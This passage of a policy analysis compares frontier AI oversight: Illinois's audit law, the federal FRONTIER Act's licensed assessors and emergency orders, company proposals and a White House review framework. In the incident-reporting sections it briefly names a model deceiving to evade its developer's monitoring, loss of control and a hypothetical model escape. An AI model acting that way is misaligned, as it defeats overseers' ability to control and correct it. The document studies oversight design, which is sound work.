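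The Act does little to prevent this. It lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including the use of outside assessors, but sets no minimum for any of them. Nobody has the power to reject a framework for being too weak. A developer can also loosen a threshold during the year, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, and the next audit will use the new wording. The assessment of internal controls goes somewhat beyond a checklist, but it covers only whether the company can keep its promises, not whether they are the right ones.

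Supporters can reply that compliance has to be verified first. Judging whether a framework is good enough has little point if the company ignores it, and SB 53 gives outsiders no reliable way to find out whether it does. Developers do break their own rules, as Anthropic did in its first year under its policy, and the public learned of those lapses only because Anthropic chose to disclose them. An auditor would have had to report any material lapse.

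There is also a case against letting the state decide what the framework contains. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a US think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Lawmakers who wrote a capability threshold into law in 2024 would probably have had to rewrite it by now.

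MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315, arguing that more capable systems need new standards. Their support shows that they expect the audit to be tolerable, which could mean either that it is well designed or that it requires little of them.

The argument for starting with a first step is sound, but the Act does not provide for any further steps. From January 2029, the emergency management agency must report to the legislature every year and may recommend changes to the law. It could propose an adequacy assessment or a different trigger, perhaps based on the findings of the first audits. Like the California Department of Technology, it cannot make such changes itself.

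### Who may be the auditor

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, a combination close to the one Homewood and colleagues suggest. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Those standards come mostly from financial auditing and offer little guidance on questions such as whether a company properly elicited a model's abilities.

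Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether it excludes a firm that also sells the developer tax advice or security testing. Illinois has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act's rules on related services and on how long a firm may audit the same client.

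The developer also chooses its auditor and can choose another the next year. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that some evaluators described a similar pressure to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind a new registry of AI auditors, telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Illinois prohibits paying an auditor for a good result, but the auditor's hope of being hired again can have much the same effect.

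### Access, redaction and fines

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and follow limits on taking notes or copies. The Act does not designate anyone to settle disputes over what is reasonably necessary. But the report must describe the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, so a reader may be able to tell if something important is missing.

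Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

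State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still make the same redactions. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards, but the Act does not give officials a right to see it. They may therefore have to sue before they can compare the published version with the original. The Illinois legislature foresaw that officials might sometimes hold an unredacted copy, because it exempted such copies from freedom of information requests. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission receives the full audit reports of large platforms.

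Only the Attorney General can bring a case against a company for failing to have an audit, failing to publish a required document or breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Digital Services Act's 6% limit would allow a fine of about $30 million on the same company.

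California's fines already give developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. Illinois's audits strengthen that reason, because the Attorney General can use an auditor's record of deviations in court. But publication encourages developers to be specific, since customers and journalists can read the framework and the explanation for any change. It is too early to know which effect will be stronger.

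Developers may eventually be able to meet the Illinois requirements by complying with a federal law instead. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that Illinois, unlike California and New York, will accept a federal regime as equivalent only if it includes independent audits. These audits would have to cover the developer's incident reporting as well as its risk assessments, so in that respect they would have to be broader than the audits Illinois itself requires. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, includes an audit requirement modeled on the Illinois one.

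### Too few auditors

Business groups object that governments are demanding audits from a profession that barely exists. BSA, which represents software companies, made this argument about California's plans to register auditors well before Illinois passed its law. According to the California Assembly, BSA warned in 2025 that the auditing industry was still developing and that audits were costly. In September 2026, it told MLex that national and international standards were still being developed and that a separate state system would add to fragmentation.

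The shortage is probably less severe for the Illinois audit than for other kinds of review. If ten developers each needed a team of ten for three months a year, together they would need the equivalent of 25 full-time staff. That is a small part of the specialised workforce that Brundage and colleagues estimate, though many of those specialists are already busy testing models, and the EU's Code adds to the demand. Much of a compliance audit consists of checking records and interviewing staff, which accountants and lawyers already know how to do.

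Developers and auditors also have almost 18 months between the signing of the law and the first duty. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers use the time for a trial audit. A fixed date gives firms a reason to hire and train people, which a promise to wait until the profession matures does not. Large accounting firms took on the first audits under the Digital Services Act, although nobody had done that job before. Those auditors all worked from the same legal duties, however, whereas auditors in Illinois will work from a different framework for each developer.

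If the objection is right, the audits will probably produce superficial reports signed by qualified auditors. The Act does little to prevent this, because it does not license auditors or require anyone to check their work.

### States that are building the profession first

California is trying to establish a pool of AI auditors before it requires audits. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organizations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that the registry would help identify reliable auditors "should such auditing be required by law in the future". The verification scheme is voluntary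 (Telecompaper, *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*), so it has no audit trigger.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported these laws too. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company would prefer Congress to set consistent rules for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information, but that California could help establish them in the meantime.

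Virginia is moving more slowly. Its SB 384 provides for a study of independent verification but does not require audits of developers. MLex lists Virginia and Connecticut among the states that have set up working groups and pilot programmes to evaluate the idea. A study carries little risk of superficial audits, but it produces no audit reports to learn from.

On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory AI safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The proposals include independent monitors inside AI laboratories and emergency shutdowns, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Such monitors could notice a problem as it arose, while an Illinois auditor might not arrive for months.

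### Carnegie's advice on whom to cover and how to verify

Eight days before Newsom's announcement, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published advice on carrying out laws like SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), by Marta Ziosi and twelve colleagues, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the first California must make, because it will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The state can revisit that choice during the yearly review of SB 53's definitions.

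The Carnegie report recommends that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, since they hold most of the technical expertise, and that government bodies check their claims. It argues that acting too early could lock in ineffective policies, that acting too late could leave society exposed, and that laws of this kind help by producing evidence for later decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation would object that SB 53 does much more for trust than for verification. The Carnegie group partly agrees, since it wants California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

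Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the group, is at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Regulators, auditors and developers all recruit from the same small number of experts, which makes it harder for Illinois developers to find a competent, independent auditor.

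## The FRONTIER Act: two tiers of outside review

In July 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill would require yearly audits nationwide, similar to those in Illinois. It would also make the largest developers hire a licensed outside assessor to judge whether their safety frameworks are good enough, which the Illinois audit does not do. Compute, revenue and spending determine which companies need these reviews, but a new model capability can later require the assessor to reopen an earlier conclusion.

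### From discussion draft to bill

The bill grew out of a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft ran to 269 pages and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Licensed assessors would have audited large developers twice a year, and IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft shielded the assessors from liability. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime".

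Its treatment of state law drew more opposition. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing this, according to King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, written for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill.

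The FRONTIER Act is shorter than the draft and blocks fewer state laws. King quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written" but considers the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier AI, praised the auditing rules in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, though she still wanted changes to the text. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online essay, describes the loss of the draft's whistleblower protections as a drawback. Employees could still report an incident to the government, but the new bill would not protect them against dismissal.

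### Who would need a review

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on how much the company and its affiliates have earned, and how much they have spent on developing AI, over the previous 36 months.

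| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit, and continuing adequacy assessment by an IVO |

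The FRONTIER Act counts spending so that smaller companies can build new technology without "unnecessary federal red tape", according to a statement in U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Ball and Ramakrishnan also favour a spending threshold. The bill counts money spent on training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, but does not mention the cost of running finished models for customers. A company that uses the same data centres for both would have to divide their cost between the two, and near a threshold, how it does so could determine its tier.

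The federal bill's revenue threshold for an audit is far lower than Illinois's. The bill sets it at $50 million over three years, an average of less than $17 million a year, while Illinois requires more than $500 million in a single year. A developer that earned $200 million a year and spent $1 billion on AI over three years would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois.

A company has to meet both conditions of a tier, and King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. It would then fall outside both higher tiers and need neither an audit nor a safety framework. It would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on any model it released, but a model kept for its own research would need no such report. King suggests that either condition should be enough. That would close the gap, but it would also make a bank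 with $5 billion in revenue a very large frontier developer if it trained a single model above 10^26 operations.

The bill applies its thresholds on the first day of every month, so it would cover a growing company sooner than Illinois would. If a company with a frontier model passed the second of the bill's two thresholds in March 2028, it would qualify on 1 April and would have to hire an auditor by 30 June. Illinois uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that passed the threshold in March would not qualify until the following January.

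The definition of an affiliate needs redrafting. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a parent that owns an AI developer directly. A later version could easily correct this.

### A compliance audit with a minimum standard behind it

The yearly audit closely follows the Illinois model, including what the auditor must report and the ban on tying payment to the result. The main difference is that a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law and review them every year. If those requirements were demanding, a developer could no longer pass the audit by promising very little. But the bill lists only the subjects the requirements must address, including the risk thresholds a developer uses to judge whether a model has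 a dangerous capability. The Under Secretary could set a floor for those thresholds or merely require each developer to state its own.

The bill also sets heavier penalties than Illinois, which limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million. The bill allows up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a developer that went without an audit for a year could owe up to $365 million.

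### How a licensed assessor would judge adequacy

For very large developers, the bill adds review by an independent verification organization. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In that proposal, the government would set the goal, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to reach it.

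An organisation that wants a licence must give the Under Secretary a plan setting out the benchmarks and methods it will use, how it will prescribe corrections and check that they are made, how it will keep its methods up to date, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on these decisions.

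Very large developers must hire an assessor within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June 2027. If the first such licence followed three months later, the duty would begin at the end of September 2028. But the bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so a slow or reluctant Under Secretary could postpone every adequacy assessment indefinitely.

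The assessor may ask for unredacted records, interviews with staff and access to systems. The developer may impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules, but must tailor them narrowly to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The assessor must describe in the report any restriction that seriously limits the work. The assessment also covers models the developer uses only internally, which avoids the European argument over models that have not reached the market.

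The assessor decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. It sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't hold back bad news. A fixed exchange follows. For a report that arrives on 1 March, the latest dates would be:

1. By 15 March, the developer tells the assessor what it has done, or will do, about the recommended corrections.
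2. By 22 March, the assessor gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
3. By 31 March, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the assessor's report.

The bill does not explicitly require the developer to make the corrections. The developer can be fined for failing to hire an assessor, give access, reply or publish, but a prompt reply that rejected every recommendation might satisfy those requirements. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and these may add the missing requirement.

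If the assessor finds that gaps in a model's safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison.

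How often assessors would make such referrals depends on how they read the bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, which is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so on a literal reading, a risk that exists now is imminent even if the disaster is not close. Assessors who read it that way would refer almost every serious failure. A court might expect something more urgent before it upheld an order.

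### Paying the assessor, and suing it

Developers choose their own assessors and would presumably pay them, since the bill provides no other funding. Because the country has only about five frontier developers, an assessor could pass the test of independence from the industry and still depend on a few AI companies for its income. The bill leaves the details of conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary.

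King expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants an assessor that is slow, incompetent or too expensive. But developers may also prefer a lenient one, which is why Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping". The main check on leniency is that the Under Secretary must revoke an assessor's licence on finding that models it verified lack acceptable safeguards. This duty does not apply if the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, considers the power to revoke licences one of the bill's strengths.

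This rule should discourage leniency, but it also gives assessors a reason to protect themselves by listing every weakness they can think of. Specific warnings would help the Under Secretary, but a long list of routine ones would make the serious problems harder to find.

The threat to the licence matters more because the bill removes most of the threat of a lawsuit. A licensed assessor is immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A negligent assessor would owe nothing, and a business that lost only property could not sue the assessor. Without some protection, firms might refuse the work or be unable to insure it, because a single disaster could cost far more than a small company is worth. A limit on damages might have solved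 that problem while leaving assessors with more to lose from careless work.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The assessor has to decide whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. As in Illinois, the threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

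One way to apply the standard is to compare expected values, multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $100 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster that costs $5 trillion. The expected harm is

0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion a year,

so the model passes. If the chance of disaster is 3%, the expected harm is $150 billion and the model fails. Two assessors could agree on the benefits and on the cost of a disaster, and still reach opposite verdicts because one estimated the chance at 1% and the other at 3%. There is little experience to show which is right. Koessler and colleagues would not let a decision rest on such estimates alone, and the assessor must also decide how to weigh deaths against money.

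The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the benefits in this example doubled to $200 billion, a 3% chance of disaster would become acceptable. The developer knows the most about a model's likely benefits, and a high estimate works in its favor. The people harmed in a disaster may not be the ones who benefit. Once the benefits outweigh the risk, the standard requires nothing further, even if a cheap safeguard would halve the remaining danger.

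One reason to accept a standard like this is that almost any very capable model carries some risk of catastrophe, so a rule that allowed no such risk could prohibit models that would save many lives through better medicine. Fathom argues that having a single public goal but competing methods lets assessment keep pace with the science. The Under Secretary can also narrow the disagreements by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

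But better methods may take time. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals, warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most or how they might arise. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could respond to this uncertainty by hiring the assessor whose method suited it best, as long as the Under Secretary had approved that method.

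### When a new capability reopens the assessment

Between six-monthly reports, the assessor may determine that an earlier conclusion no longer holds because of new information, "emergent model capabilities" or material changes to a model. It then has seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary. This applies if the developer's safeguards are no longer acceptable, the corrections the assessor recommended would no longer be enough, or something the developer told the government is no longer accurate.

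In this case a model's capability triggers an out-of-cycle assessment, and an outside assessor decides whether the trigger has been met. Company frameworks and the Illinois law leave that decision to the developer. The trigger applies only to companies that have passed the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The seven days begin when the assessor reaches its conclusion, which may be long after the capability appears. The bill does not expressly require a developer to tell its assessor about a surprising test result, so the assessor may learn of it only by asking the right question at the right time. An embedded evaluator would be more likely to do that than one who visited twice a year.

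The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how the deadlines might work. Suppose that on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, a licensed assessor had determined that its earlier approval of the company's safeguards no longer held. The assessor's supplemental report would have been due by 14 August, OpenAI's reply by 21 August and the assessor's opinion on the reply by 28 August. OpenAI would have had until 4 September to send its response to the Under Secretary, the day after it actually released Astra. The government would have had the assessor's report almost three weeks before the release, but under the bill it could have blocked the release only with an emergency order.

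The public might have heard nothing about it. The bill requires developers to publish the regular reports but not the supplemental ones, and it exempts assessment reports from freedom of information requests.

### Reviews after incidents and modifications

The Under Secretary can also order an ad hoc assessment of a very large developer at any time. The Under Secretary may do so to repeat or validate an assessor's findings, to check that the developer has made corrections, or to monitor a significant change in risk, such as one that follows a critical safety incident or a substantial modification. None of these events automatically triggers an assessment.

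The Under Secretary should at least hear about the incidents, because every frontier developer must report them within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. A reportable incident need not hurt anyone, and the definition includes theft of a model's weights, any loss of control, and deception by a model that evades its developer's monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk.

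The power to order an assessment does not cover merely large developers. If a model escaped from a company that had spent $9 billion, the company would have to report the escape, but its next compulsory outside review might be a compliance audit many months later. That seems a poor fit for an event-based trigger, since an escape is better evidence of danger than a company's spending.

The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model "is deployed" that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Its examples are a new way for customers to fine-tune the model, the release of its weights and a new feature. It does not list further training or more computing time per answer, although both can add dangerous abilities and the EU's Code of Practice lists both. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write more precise criteria and could try to include these two changes.

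### What can be revised, and by whom

Different parts of the system would change at different speeds.

| What may change | Who decides | How often | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, revenue and spending thresholds | Under Secretary | Review at least every two years | May only increase |
| Minimum requirements for frameworks | Under Secretary | Review at least once a year | Must cover the subjects listed in the bill |
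| The assessor's methods | The assessor, under its approved plan | As technology changes | Loses its licence if the methods become obsolete |
| A developer's own risk thresholds | The developer | Review at least once a year | Must meet the minimum requirements, and justify material changes in public within 30 days |

The Under Secretary must aim to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. The bill lists better algorithms, better hardware, falling training costs and inflation among the factors to consider. After each review, the Under Secretary publishes a decision on whether to raise the thresholds, and any change takes effect at least 180 days after its final publication.

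The power to raise thresholds but never lower them is hard to reconcile with that aim, because better algorithms can give dangerous abilities to models that need less computing. King wants the Under Secretary to be able to raise or lower the compute threshold. He would also have the law cover models that score highly on any of several demanding benchmarks chosen by the Department of Commerce. Capability would then help decide from the start which models the law covers. But someone would have to test models below the compute threshold and replace the benchmarks once they became too easy.

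Under the bill, an assessor must lose its licence if the Under Secretary finds that technology has made its methods obsolete for verifying that safeguards are acceptable. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both defeated the UK AISI's hardest simulated network, so an assessor that relied on that test alone would struggle to compare later models. The risk of losing their licences gives assessors a strong reason to develop harder tests before their current ones become obsolete.

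If there were only two or three licensed assessors, revoking one's licence might leave several developers without a review while they looked for a replacement, and the bill gives them no deadline for finding one. An official might therefore avoid making the finding that leads to revocation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number of assessors, their capacity and their independence.

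### Redactions and disputes

A developer may redact the public version of an assessor's report only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risk, public safety, national security or personal privacy. It must describe what it has removed and why. The Under Secretary receives the full report directly from the assessor, and the US Attorney General can request it and the supporting materials. In Illinois, by contrast, officials might have to sue for an unredacted copy.

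The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can request a review of a redaction they think goes too far. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction was allowed, and may read the full report in private. Journalists, researchers and the assessor can't request a review, even though the assessor knows best what is missing. The Under Secretary may also decide a review that they requested themselves.

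The review applies only to assessors' reports. For the yearly compliance audit, one clause entitles the Under Secretary to see the redacted report on request, and another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact. The second clause probably makes the first unnecessary for the Under Secretary, but it doesn't apply to the Attorney General.

### An office created in one line

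Nearly everything in the bill depends on the Under Secretary, who writes the rules, licenses the assessors, receives their reports and settles disputes. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. The bill provides no funding, no special power to hire technical experts, and only a narrow right to collect fees.

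The June draft gave most of these duties to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), along with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and the power to pay experts above normal government rates. The new bill doesn't mention CAISI. The LessWrong essay expresses doubt that a new office could find a leader, recruit staff and finish three sets of rules within 180 days. Congress could still provide money separately, and King urges it to invest in CAISI so that the government has its own technical expertise. But without experts, the office could hardly judge whether every element of an applicant's plan was adequate, and a weak licensing decision would affect every assessment that followed.

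### What would happen to the state laws

U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the bill's limits on state law are aimed at statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The bill prohibits states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside review or incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the prohibition covers existing laws. King describes the provision as applying to new state laws, which would leave existing ones in force, but the sponsors evidently mean to displace those too.

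If the sponsors are right, the bill could create a period with fewer rules than today. Its limits on state law have no delayed starting date, so they would apply on enactment, while federal frameworks and compliance audits would not be due until a year later. If the bill were enacted in mid-2027, it could cancel the first Illinois audits, due from January 2028, and federal audits would not be due until about six months after that date.

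### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published on 2 June 2026, raised the same timing problem. Khan (2026) examined the proposal clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She warned that Congress could easily override the state laws long before the federal tests and assessors meant to replace them existed.

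OpenAI proposed three kinds of outside review. Large developers would have a yearly compliance audit. Once CAISI had the expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards. Developers "above specified capability thresholds" would also undergo periodic assessments by CAISI-certified organisations. These assessments would first examine progress towards self-improving AI, powerful models in internal use, and the security and monitoring around them.

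The blueprint therefore proposes a real capability threshold for outside assessment, which the FRONTIER Act does not, but it doesn't specify what the threshold is. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure self-improvement or loss of control, and that CAISI would develop the measures with the companies it was measuring. She argues that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. She also asks why the government should build a private profession of assessors for roughly five frontier developers when it might do the work faster and more independently itself.

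OpenAI's proposal would not let CAISI block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the rule would be weakest when the government was most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead. The FRONTIER Act does not require a government test before release, but it lets the Secretary of Commerce stop a model.

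In September OpenAI backed the audit proposal in the FRONTIER Act. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company supported parts of the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). OpenAI had already called for yearly outside audits in its June blueprint. It could still oppose other parts of the bill, such as the emergency orders, which go well beyond that blueprint.

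### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic had seemed to want more government power than OpenAI did. Khan reports that in June Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress, and that Politico published on 16 October 2026, was more cautious. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the draft would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not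 precise enough".

Without licensing, evaluators could start work before a new federal office had written its rules, and no official who disliked their findings could revoke their licences. But no official would check their competence or independence either. Requiring a court hearing first would protect a developer from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but a dangerous model could cause harm while the hearing was pending. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order before any hearing, and without notice if the danger is too urgent, but must justify the order at a hearing if the developer asks for one. Courts can review the decision only after a final order, except on constitutional claims.

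### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as pending before Energy and Commerce. Trahan and a fellow Democrat, Don Beyer, were urging faster action that month (U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). A day later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

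## The White House review framework: government testing by unpublished criteria

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, but the US government already reviews some frontier models before release under an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order asks developers to take part voluntarily. Unlike the state laws, it bases its threshold on a model's capabilities, which the government measures. But the threshold is classified, and the White House has declined to publish the framework that explains how the review works.

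### From 90 days to 30

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

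The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) describes this as a change from a mandatory review to a voluntary one. However, Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the May draft was already voluntary and that both versions ruled out compulsory licensing. Some officials had earlier compared their stricter plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them.

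Even the shorter, 30-day window could delay a release. If the government had received GPT-6 Astra on 7 August, the day OpenAI first warned about the model, a 30-day review could have lasted until 6 September, three days after the actual release. A 90-day review could have lasted until 5 November.

### A capability threshold that the government measures

The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Officials share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

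*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says a workable mandatory system would also need this benchmark, because it could be used to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Company frameworks and the Illinois law leave that measurement to the developer.

Developers can decline the review, so the order does not create an audit trigger in the strict sense. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might score low on it.

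### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models without using the new process. It applied export controls, which restrict the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners, to Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice the general public lost access.

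Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the decision apparently followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak. It calls the decision arbitrary because there was no formal testing or agreed threshold behind it. The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the export category for model weights depended on a Biden administration rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

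The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini mentions no test that the models had to pass first.

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government had vetted the partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", since the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, and it took place the next day. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

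Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, making the review "voluntary" in name only. The timing supports him, because OpenAI accepted its delay two weeks after Anthropic lost its market. But OpenAI had called for a stronger government testing centre earlier that month, so it may have had other reasons to cooperate.

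### What is known about the framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials discussed the framework with a group of invited companies and said they would not publish it.

Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended that meeting or heard about it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account, and the table combines it with the terms of the order.

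| Question | What is known or reported | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | It covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. | How officials decide what is "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk |
| What is the test? | A classified benchmark measures cyber capabilities. | The tasks, and the score that makes a model a covered one |
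| Who carries out the review? | Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and the NSA director decides which models qualify. | Who settles a disagreement about a model's risks |
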